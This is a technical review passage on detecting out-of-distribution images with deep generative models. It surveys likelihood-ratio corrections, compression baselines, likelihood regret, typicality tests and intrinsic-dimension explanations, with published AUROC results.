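For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the log-likelihood of an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. In maps of each pixel's contribution, the black background dominated the likelihood, while the likelihood ratio depended mostly on the garment or digit. Using the ratio instead of the likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

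The method was originally designed for DNA, and it helped there too. Ren and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 250-letter fragments from ten groups of bacteria known before 2011, and tested it on sixty groups discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on how many letters were G or C, a property that varies between bacteria but does not identify them. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, which is modest but better than any of the classifier-based detectors they tried.

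Ren and colleagues chose the amount of corruption, $\mu$, using a second unfamiliar dataset, which was NotMNIST (letters in many typefaces) for the FashionMNIST model and greyscale CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-10 model. Across nine combinations of $\mu$ and a penalty on large weights, the AUROC for NotMNIST ranged from 0.358 to 0.798. They also tried choosing without any real unfamiliar data, using FashionMNIST images with 2% of the pixels randomised. This led to a setting that reached 0.958 on MNIST digits but only 0.414 on NotMNIST, which is worse than guessing.

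In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) showed the same weakness by changing only the brightness of the test images. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, used CelebA's faces as the unfamiliar data, and tried several ways of corrupting the background model's training images. The table gives AUROCs for two of these corruptions.

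| Brightness of the faces | Random noise | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times normal | 0.010 | 0.941 |
| 0.6 times | 0.205 | 0.657 |
| Normal | 0.333 | 0.458 |
| 1.4 times | 0.721 | 0.019 |
| 1.8 times | 0.870 | 0.004 |

The two columns show opposite trends, plausibly because darkening an image lowers its contrast and so makes it smoother. A background model trained on noisy images gives smooth images low density, which raises the ratio and makes dark faces look familiar, whereas one trained on blurred images gives them high density, so dark faces look unfamiliar. Two other corruptions produced smaller swings, but their average AUROCs were only 0.511 and 0.519. The test used a VAE, and the background ratio works poorly on VAEs, so the swings might be smaller for PixelCNN++.

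### Lossless compressors as the second model

A file compressor needs no training and no choice of corruption. Serrà and colleagues subtracted the compressed size $L(x)$ from the model's bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x).$$

Because code lengths correspond to probabilities, $S$ is a negative log-likelihood ratio, and high values suggest that an image is out-of-distribution. Zero is a natural threshold, since $S$ is positive when a general-purpose compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than a model trained on the familiar data.

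With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and the FLIF compressor, the AUROC rose from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN, from 0.621 to 0.863 for CelebA and from 0.609 to 0.931 for traffic signs. The AUROC depends heavily on the compressor. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, Glow reached 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 was the best of the three, at 0.974.

These figures compare unfamiliar images with the images the model was trained on, which makes detection look easier than it is. Glow's $S$ also separated CIFAR-10's test images from its training images with an AUROC of 0.618, although a sound detector should get 0.5. This casts doubt especially on the 0.736 for CIFAR-100. When Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the method with held-out images and PNG compression, they got 0.754 for SVHN and 0.573 for CIFAR-100.

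The correction can also worsen a detector that already worked. A Glow trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 by low likelihood with an AUROC of 0.983, and subtracting the PNG size lowered this to 0.744. The correction removes the effect of complexity, which in this case had distinguished the CIFAR-10 images from the training data.

Lu and colleagues object that such corrections improve detection without removing the bias toward simple images. They applied a JPEG-based correction to Glow and ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the corrected score. This ranking still had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with a ranking by JPEG size, smallest first, and 0.98 with PixelCNN++'s ranking.

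That result is hard to interpret. The correlation of 0.96 is higher than any that Lu and colleagues report for an uncorrected model (PixelCNN++ has 0.90), but subtracting complexity should have weakened it. They give no formula for the correction. They define "JPEG complexity" as the *negative* of the file size, so that larger values mean simpler images, and label the corrected model "Glow+JPEG complexity". If they literally added that quantity to the log-likelihood, they strengthened its bias toward simple images, whereas Serrà and colleagues' formula would have cancelled that bias. The ranking would then not be evidence for or against the correction. The experiment is worth repeating with the formula written out.

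### A model of images in general

Schirrmeister and colleagues argue that the second model should be as similar to the first as possible, because PNG and a Glow encode smoothness differently. They trained a general Glow on 80 Million Tiny Images and used its weights to initialize the Glow they trained on the familiar data. The general model needs to be trained only once and can then be used with any familiar dataset within its range. The table gives AUROCs for the familiar-data Glow alone and with each of three second terms.

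| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood alone | PNG | General Glow | General PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Unlike PNG, the general Glow improves on the likelihood in every row, including the one where the likelihood already worked. The general PixelCNN++ is a better density model than the general Glow, yet as a second term for Glow it fails badly on SVHN and LSUN. Its advantage over Glow is much larger on the CIFAR datasets than on SVHN, so subtracting its log-likelihood penalises the familiar images most. A PixelCNN++ with the general Glow as its second term had an AUROC of 0.948 for SVHN, so combining different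 model types does not always do harm.

Near-OOD data remain difficult to detect. The general Glow separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 only slightly, perhaps because both are small samples of the same broad range of photographs.

Schirrmeister and colleagues also used the general images during training, as examples of unfamiliar data. They added a loss that treats the ratio as the output of a two-way classifier and pushes it towards "unfamiliar" for every general image. This raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.986 for SVHN and from 0.668 to 0.845 for CIFAR-100. With this loss, the method is close to training a classifier to separate familiar images from others, and its success depends on a suitable choice of other images.

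### Drawing the lower latent layers from the prior

A hierarchical VAE can supply both terms of the comparison by itself, because its latent layers separate fine detail from overall content. To find out why such a model gives unfamiliar images high likelihood, Havtorn and colleagues trained one on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, fed both the same images, and compared their features layer by layer. The features correlated strongly in the early layers and less towards the top. The lowest latent layer thus describes edges and strokes that clothes and digits share. The model trained on FashionMNIST can use this layer to encode a digit's strokes and reconstruct the digit almost perfectly, although its training data contained no digits. This makes the reconstruction term of the likelihood bound high.

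The other part of the bound, the penalty for unusual latent values, also does little to help identify the digit as out-of-distribution. This penalty is a sum over all latent dimensions, and in the greyscale model the lowest layer has $14 \times 14 \times 8 = 1{,}568$ of them, the middle layer 16 and the top layer 8. A digit should stand out from clothes in the top layer, but an unusual value there hardly changes the total.

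Havtorn and colleagues therefore prevent the lower layers from seeing the image. The encoder sets only the layers above level $k$, and the model draws the $k$ lowest layers from its own conditional prior, meaning from what the upper layers lead it to expect. The resulting bound, which comes from earlier work on a deep VAE called BIVA, is

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p_\theta(z_{>k})}{q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x)}\right], \qquad z_{>k}\sim q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x),\quad z_{\le k}\sim p_\theta(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k}).$$

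With this bound, the reconstruction of a digit looks like a piece of clothing. The effect on faces is subtler. As more layers rely on the prior, sunglasses first turn into ordinary glasses, which are more common, and then disappear.

The detection statistic is the loss from this restriction, $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k} = \mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^{>k}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary bound. High values are suspicious. Each bound equals $\log p_\theta(x)$ minus a divergence from the true posterior, so the log-likelihood cancels exactly:

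$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})\,q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big).$$

The published averages show how this works and how much depends on $k$. The first three columns of numbers are bits per dimension under each bound, and the last two are the differences from the ordinary bound. (The greyscale values are small because the model treats pixels as black or white.)

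| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary bound | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | Loss, $k=1$ | Loss, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.579 | 0.056 | 0.159 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.564 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.74 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 14.1 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.62 | 10.2 | 64.0 | 7.6 | 61.4 |

MNIST loses several times as much as FashionMNIST at either level. SVHN loses more than CIFAR-10 only at $k=2$. At $k=1$ it loses about half as much, so the statistic would on average make SVHN look more familiar than the training data. Havtorn and colleagues suggest computing the statistic at every $k$ and flagging an input that deviates significantly at any of them. But their published AUROCs use whichever $k$ worked best for each unfamiliar dataset, information a deployed detector would not have.

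With that advantage, the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 0.268 to 0.984, with 250 samples used to tighten the ordinary bound. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN it was 0.811, or 0.891 with the deeper BIVA. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, where the likelihood already worked, it fell from 0.992 to 0.939, a much smaller loss than PNG caused in Glow.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, also compare two bounds from one VAE, but they tighten the bound where Havtorn and colleagues loosen it. An encoder learns to propose latent vectors for the training data in general. For a single test image one can do better by adjusting the encoder to that image alone, with the decoder fixed. The gain is the likelihood regret:

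$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\tau}\,\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\tau) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi),$$

where $\phi$ is the trained encoder and $\tau$ stands for the mean and variance of the latent distribution for this one image. In practice the refit takes 100 gradient steps on the encoder's weights. A familiar image should gain little, because the encoder already handles such images well, and an unfamiliar one should gain more.

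Refitting the decoder along with the encoder makes the method fail, because a flexible decoder can learn any single image, whether or not it resembles the training data. When Xiao and colleagues refitted both networks, the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST fell from 0.988 to 0.124. With the decoder fixed, the model's true log-likelihood for the image can't change, so the regret measures only how much of the gap between the bound and that log-likelihood came from a poor encoding. The published algorithm estimates both terms with a bound that approaches the true log-likelihood as the number of samples grows. With unlimited samples the regret would shrink to zero, so the method depends on the estimate being imperfect.

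Xiao and colleagues compared several statistics on the same VAE, trained on CIFAR-10, which makes the comparison fairer than one across different models. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Regret | PNG correction | Background ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.265 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.447 |
| LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.632 |
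| One colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.470 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 1.000 |

Regret is the only score in the table that never drops sharply, though 0.7 on faces and scenes is too low for a usable detector. The background ratio, which reached 0.931 on SVHN with PixelCNN++, fails here. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the VAE's narrow latent vector, which smooths over individual pixels and leaves little difference between the two models.

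The PNG correction may fail on noise partly because of a mix-up in units. Xiao and colleagues list the VAE's average on noise as 5.98 bits per dimension, which is impossible because it is below the noise's entropy of 8 bits. But in their text they give the difference between noise and CIFAR-10 as 1.86 nats, and 5.98 nats would be 8.6 bits, which is possible. If they subtracted a file size in bits from a likelihood in nats, the file size counted 1.44 times as much as it should have. In bits the difference would be 2.7, perhaps enough for the correction to work on noise. Serrà and colleagues' averages may also be in nats, since 2.21 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 would be far better than the original PixelCNN++'s 2.92.

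Computing regret takes about 0.3 seconds per image longer than computing the likelihood alone, and the refit must run separately for every input. Choi, Yoon and colleagues replace it with an approximation that needs only one gradient with respect to the parameters.

### Guesses about the unfamiliar data

Regret and the hierarchical ratio use no second dataset, but both still depend on an assumption about the unfamiliar data. Havtorn and colleagues say their hierarchical ratio assumes that unfamiliar data differ in content, and would probably fail if they differed only in low-level statistics, for example because of a different camera or sensor noise. Regret needs the encoder to handle unfamiliar images noticeably worse than familiar ones, and its AUROC for SVHN fell from 0.875 to 0.79 when the VAE had four times as many channels.

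When the second model is explicit, detection improves if that model better matches the unfamiliar data. Schirrmeister and colleagues tested this on four types of MRI brain scan, produced by different scanner settings. They treated one type as familiar and the other three as unfamiliar. The likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.533. Subtracting the log-likelihood of the model of tiny photographs raised it to 0.683. Subtracting that of a model trained on all four types of scan raised it to 0.783, but this model's training data included the types it was supposed to help detect.

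## High density with little probability

Another family of explanations starts from the definition of density as probability per unit of volume. A region can be extremely dense and still hold almost no probability if it is small enough. On this view, the high likelihood of unfamiliar images is not a distortion to remove by subtracting a second likelihood. The small volume could explain why a model gives a plain grey image a far higher density than any photograph and yet never generates a plain grey image.

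### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

The standard Gaussian shows the effect in its simplest form. In as many dimensions as a small colour image has pixel values, its log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac12\|x\|^2 - \tfrac D2\log 2\pi, \qquad D = 3{,}072.$$

The density peaks at the origin, but samples don't fall there. The squared distance $\|x\|^2$ is a sum of 3,072 independent terms, each with mean 1, so it is close to 3,072 for nearly every sample. The distance is then close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. At that distance the log-density is $3{,}072/2 = 1{,}536$ lower than at the origin, so the origin is $e^{1536}$, or about $10^{667}$, times denser than a typical sample. Yet fewer than one sample in ten trillion comes within a distance of 50.

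Very little volume lies near the origin. The probability that a sample lands at distance $r$ from the origin is proportional to $r^{D-1}e^{-r^2/2}$, the area of a sphere of that radius times the density on it. Halving the distance from 55.4 to 27.7 raises the density by a factor of $e^{1152}$ but shrinks the sphere's area by a factor of $2^{3071}$, or about $e^{2129}$.

The density is still highest at the origin, so a ball of radius 1 around it is more likely to contain a sample than a ball of radius 1 around any point on the shell. The shell holds nearly all the probability only because so many such balls fit into it.

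Most flows use this Gaussian for their latent vectors, but the paradox does not arise because they map house numbers close to the origin. The origin's advantage over the shell is 0.72 bits per dimension, while SVHN's advantage over CIFAR-10 in the original Glow experiment was 1.075, and the latent term there was slightly higher for CIFAR-10. If the shell is relevant to images, it is as an analogy for the model's density in pixel space.

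### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, drew this analogy and built a detector on it. They borrowed a definition from information theory. For a distribution $p$ with entropy $\mathbb{H}[p]$, the typical set contains the sequences of $N$ inputs whose average negative log-likelihood is within a small $\epsilon$ of the entropy:

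$$\Big|\,-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \log p(x_n) - \mathbb{H}[p]\,\Big| \le \epsilon .$$

When $N$ is large, nearly every sequence of independent samples belongs to this set. For a single draw from the standard Gaussian, the condition becomes $\tfrac12\big|D - \|x\|^2\big| \le \epsilon$, which describes the shell. One draw is enough because its 3,072 coordinates are independent and so behave like a long sequence. The pixels of a photograph are not independent, so the theory gives no guarantee for a single image.

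The test takes a batch of $M$ images and works as follows:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training set, as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw many batches of $M$ images from held-out in-distribution data, with replacement, and record how far each batch's average lies from that estimate.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Flag a new batch if its distance exceeds the threshold.

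Unlike Bishop's rule, this test flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. The test flagged at most 5% of familiar batches.

| Model | Trained on | Unfamiliar data | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Glow | ImageNet | SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
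| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VAE | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Batch size matters so much because averaging the likelihoods of $M$ independent images narrows their spread by a factor of $\sqrt M$. With 25 images, even a modest shift in a dataset's average likelihood is easy to detect. But a deployed classifier usually receives its inputs one at a time, and a batch test helps only if the whole batch comes from one source.

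The test fails on some pairs of datasets at any batch size. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at 150 images. With a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of the CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of CelebA's own test images, so no threshold could have worked. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain such failures by noting that the test measures only the sum of a dataset's entropy and its divergence from the model, so data with lower entropy and a correspondingly larger divergence will pass. *Forte* (2024) later estimated the typical set from the features of self-supervised networks instead of pixels, on the hypothesis that pixel models fail to capture the content that distinguishes near-OOD images.

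The typical set is defined using the model's entropy, which one would naturally estimate from the model's own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this, but detection was markedly worse than with the training set, so they used the training set instead. Despite its name, the resulting test measures distance from the training data's average likelihood, and the training data may well lie outside the model's typical set. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) applied the test to generative adversarial networks, image generators trained in competition with a classifier, and found the training images outside the typical set of every network tested. SVHN images were sometimes closer to the set than the training images were.

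Nalisnick and colleagues also tested for the shell directly, flagging images whose latent vectors lie at an unusual distance from the origin. With the Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, this test caught no MNIST batches at any of the three batch sizes. With the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it caught only 35% of SVHN batches of 25 images. The two-sided likelihood test does much better, but it would catch any dataset with an unusual average likelihood, whatever the cause. Its success is therefore weak evidence that typicality explains the paradox.

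### Patterns in the prediction errors

Very different vectors can be the same distance from the origin. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) constructs an example by taking the two coordinates of a point on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$ centered at the origin and repeating them until they fill all $D$ places. The vector's squared length is exactly $D$, so it lies on the shell, although it looks nothing like random noise.

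Their alternative looks for patterns instead of length. If an autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++ has learned the data well, the scaled errors of its pixel predictions should be uncorrelated, like white noise. On unfamiliar images, the errors should retain some structure that the model failed to predict. The Box–Pierce statistic, from the study of time series, measures that structure:

$$Q = D\sum_{l}\hat\rho_l^{\,2},$$

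where $\hat\rho_l$ is the correlation between errors $l$ places apart. For images, Wang and colleagues include only distances of whole rows, which compare each pixel with those above and below it. The test needs only the model's predicted means to be accurate, a weaker demand than an accurate density.

The table compares AUROCs for single images. The two-sided test flags an image whose likelihood is far above or below the in-distribution median, which is essentially the typicality test with $M=1$. The Gaussian is multivariate and fitted to the pixels. The white-noise test in the last row uses a linear model of the VAE's reconstruction errors.

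| Model | Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Two-sided | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, unrelated classes | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
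| VAE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, unrelated classes | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

The two-sided rule only partly fixes the SVHN failure and makes CelebA detection worse. The white-noise test is more reliable, but on SVHN it works about as well with a plain Gaussian as with a deep network. Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual pairs of datasets differ mostly in low-level statistics, so success on them is weak evidence that a model has learned what the images depict. The near-OOD rows support this conclusion for PixelCNN++ but not for the VAE.

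The Gaussian's 0.02 also contradicts the 1.0 that Just and Ghosal reported for the same kind of Gaussian on the same pair. Preprocessing may explain the discrepancy, since slight differences can greatly change the likelihood in directions where the Gaussian has tiny variance. Until the discrepancy is resolved, that Gaussian can't count as a counterexample to Nalisnick and colleagues' claim that constant-volume flows with log-concave latent densities must reverse. Wang and colleagues suggest that if a Gaussian fails like a deep model, the cause may lie in high-dimensional probability rather than in deep networks.

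### How widely image densities vary

The shell depends on samples having nearly equal density. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025), photographs turn out to be nothing like that. The method trains a network $U(y,t)$ to output the negative log-density of an image $y = x + \text{noise}$, where $t$ is the variance of the noise. It fits both derivatives of $U$ to known targets:

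$$\nabla_y U = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{y-x}{t}\,\Big|\,y\right], \qquad \partial_t U = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{D}{2t}-\frac{\|y-x\|^2}{2t^2}\,\Big|\,y\right].$$

The first is the negative of the input score, which diffusion models already learn. Alone, it determines how density varies within each cluster of data but not the relative density of separate clusters, because there is no data between them to learn from. Adding noise merges the clusters, so the derivative with respect to the noise level determines their relative densities. At the highest noise level the distribution is nearly a Gaussian with known entropy, which sets the normalizing constant.

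A trained network evaluates 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while an ordinary score network takes more than three hours for the same calculation. Guth and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate halves of ImageNet, at 64 by 64 pixels. With 100,000 training images each, the two networks assigned almost the same log-density to every image. The values therefore do not come from the chance selection of training images, though both networks could still share an error.

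Across the 50,000 test images, the density varied by a factor of about $10^{14{,}000}$. 50,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in the same 4,096 dimensions would span a factor of roughly $10^{160}$, since the log-density has a standard deviation of 45 nats. The densest images show small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least dense are full of fine texture. The log-densities follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution that usually describes the maximum of many random quantities. Its long tail here consists of very dense images. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) compares synthetic training images against this spread.

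A finite dataset can contain images of both extremely high and extremely low density only if the low-density region is larger in volume by nearly the same enormous factor by which its density is lower. This confirms that higher density does not imply higher probability, but it undermines the single-image typicality test, because a dataset with such a spread has no narrow band of normal likelihoods.

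Guth and colleagues also measured where the volume comes from. They define the effective dimension around an image $x$ as

$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t) = \frac1t\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|x - \mathbb{E}[x\mid y]\big\|^2 .$$

If the data near $x$ lie along a surface with few dimensions, an ideal denoiser can remove all the noise except the part along the surface, so the remaining error measures the surface's dimension. Over a wide range of noise levels, the dimensions measured for different images spanned almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096, and images with high density had low-dimensional surroundings.

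### Density near low-dimensional surfaces

Kamkari and colleagues had proposed the year before that this relation between density and dimension causes the paradox. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar component spreads out by $\sigma$ in two directions and by a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third, like a sheet of paper. The unfamiliar component, far away, spreads out by $\sigma$ in only one direction, like a thread, and has a total probability of only $\delta$. The ratio of the two peak densities is

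$$\frac{p_\theta(\mu_{\text{out}})}{p_\theta(\mu_{\text{in}})} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-9}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$, the thread is a thousand times denser than the sheet, yet only one sample in a billion comes from it. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the density on the thread grows without limit while its probability stays the same. This mismatch can arise much more easily with images, where the unfamiliar component can be thin in many more directions than the familiar one. If it is thin in $k$ more directions, the factor $\sigma/\varepsilon$ in the density ratio becomes $(\sigma/\varepsilon)^k$. With a hundred such directions and $\sigma/\varepsilon = 10$, a component with probability $10^{-50}$ would still be about $10^{50}$ times denser.

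Whether high density around a point amounts to much probability depends on the local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of directions in which the model's density extends around that point. The probability within a small radius $R$ grows roughly as $R^{\text{LID}}$. This also explains why the reversal occurs for simpler images but not for more complex ones. A model can give simple, low-dimensional images high density while assigning them almost no probability. Equally high density across a more complex, higher-dimensional set of images would take up a lot of probability, so those images would appear among the model's samples.

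Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local intrinsic dimension (LID) from a trained model. For a flow, they count the singular values of the map from latent vector to image that exceed a threshold, because smaller values correspond to directions the flow has compressed almost completely. For a diffusion model, they add slight noise to the image many times and collect the input scores of the noisy copies. These scores point back towards the surface, so the number of independent directions among them equals the total number of image dimensions minus the LID. In both cases, they set the threshold using local principal component analysis of the training data.

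Their detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and its LID are both high. The table gives AUROCs.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Flow: likelihood | Flow: with LID | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: with LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
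| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.796 | 0.855 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The large gains are good evidence that unfamiliar images with high likelihood have low LID. The absence of losses is less informative, because the scoring method guarantees it. A detector with two thresholds has no single ROC curve, so Kamkari and colleagues try all pairs of thresholds and keep the best detection rate for each false-alarm rate. Some pairs ignore LID altogether, so the result can't be worse than that of likelihood alone. In practice, someone has to set both thresholds without seeing the unfamiliar data. If familiar images differ in dimension as widely as Guth and colleagues found, the false alarms would probably fall mostly on simple images.

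The account explains how high density and rarity can coexist, but not why the model's high-density surfaces include images of house numbers in particular. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the earlier finding that flows learn local pixel relations common to most images, and they assume that other models behave similarly. They also caution that their dimension estimator for diffusion models gives very different values from established methods. The detector still works, probably because it needs only the relative order of the estimates.

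### The objection that the model is wrong

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the typical set is the wrong explanation for these failures. They begin with an impossibility theorem about detectors that compute a number $\phi(x)$ from an input $x$ and flag the input if that number is unusual. Unless $\phi(x)$ determines $x$ almost completely, one can construct another distribution by rearranging probability among inputs that share the same value of $\phi$. The detector then flags inputs from the new distribution exactly as often as inputs from the original one, so it distinguishes them no better than chance.

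If we sample points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and flip the sign of the second coordinate of every point in the upper left or lower right quadrant, all the points end up in the other two quadrants. Their distances from the origin don't change, so their densities under the Gaussian don't either. Neither the likelihood nor the typicality test can detect the change, even with perfect knowledge of the Gaussian. No detector of this kind works against every OOD distribution, so anyone who proposes one has to specify which OOD data it is meant to detect.

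Zhang and colleagues read the typical-set explanation as a claim about the true distribution of the data. On that reading, house numbers would lie in a dense but improbable region of the true CIFAR-10 distribution, and the process that produced CIFAR-10 would eventually produce one. Perfect detection would then be impossible in principle, because the same image could come from either source. A wrong model could also detect better than the true distribution. To demonstrate this, Zhang and colleagues treated a pretrained Glow as the true distribution, drew 40,000 samples from it and trained a second Glow on them for only 50 epochs. The second model fitted the samples worse (3.67 bits per dimension, against 3.45) but separated them better from CelebA's faces (an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96).

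They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. In a long series of flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the single most probable series is all heads. The typical set excludes it because typical series have about 75% heads. Replacing one of the typical series with the all-heads series gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The typical set's high probability and small size therefore can't justify flagging the all-heads series. The same argument applies to the origin of the Gaussian.

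Zhang and colleagues find it more plausible that the true distributions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, though they concede that nobody can test this. The true CIFAR-10 density of an SVHN image would then be zero, and it would stay zero under any change of coordinates, even though such a change can reorder positive densities. Bishop's rule would therefore work perfectly with a perfect model, so its failures must come from errors in the trained model.

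A small error is enough to give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 unfamiliar ones. Each unfamiliar image now has a probability of $10^{-6}$, slightly more than the $0.99\times10^{-6}$ of each familiar one. The average log-likelihood of familiar data falls by only about 0.01 nats. Spread over 3,072 dimensions, that would be about 0.000005 bits per dimension, far too small to show up in a benchmark. If there are only 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% is enough. On this view, the typicality test works because it corrects a known error of the models, which assign some unfamiliar data too high a likelihood.

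### Replies

Kamkari and colleagues agree that CIFAR-10 and SVHN probably don't overlap, but they reject poor fit as the cause, because their models give even generated samples lower likelihood than unfamiliar images. This doesn't rule out poor fit, because nearly all samples in Zhang and colleagues' example are also familiar images with lower probability than the unfamiliar ones. In both accounts, the model is good almost everywhere but wrong in a region of tiny volume. Kamkari and colleagues also found that generated samples almost always had lower likelihood than real in-distribution images. A perfect model would give both the same distribution of likelihoods, so this is evidence of poor fit.

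An experiment by Wang and colleagues is a better reply because the true distribution is known. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution, and made outliers by setting half of the latent vector to zero. The VAE gave these outliers higher density than its ordinary samples. A PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 of those samples also correctly ranked the outliers higher. An energy-based model, which learns an unnormalised density, separated the two groups much less than it should have. High likelihood for outliers therefore doesn't prove that a model is wrong. But the VAE can generate these outliers by construction, so the experiment can't show that the CIFAR-10 distribution could produce house numbers.

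Zhang and colleagues' conclusion depends heavily on the overlap being exactly zero. Suppose the source of CIFAR-10 produced SVHN-like images with some minute probability $\delta$. By Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's entropy condition, even the true density would then be higher for house numbers on average if

$$\mathbb{H}[p^*] - \mathbb{H}[q] > \log_2\frac1\delta \quad\text{(in bits)}.$$

If the entropies differ by 0.1 bits per dimension, or 307 bits per image, any $\delta$ above $10^{-92}$ is enough. Good models reach about 2.06 bits per dimension on SVHN and 2.83 on CIFAR-10, so a difference of 0.1 seems a cautious guess. No dataset could be large enough to distinguish such a $\delta$ from zero. Zhang and colleagues may well be right that today's models are in error, but Bishop's rule could still fail with a nearly perfect model.

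### Structure in the latent noise

The impossibility theorem does not rule out detectors that measure more than the likelihood. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) return to the latent Gaussian to build one. They train a continuous flow and run it backwards to turn an image into a noise vector. If the image comes from the training distribution, the vector's 3,072 entries should look like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A single image supplies thousands of values to test, so the method doesn't need a batch.

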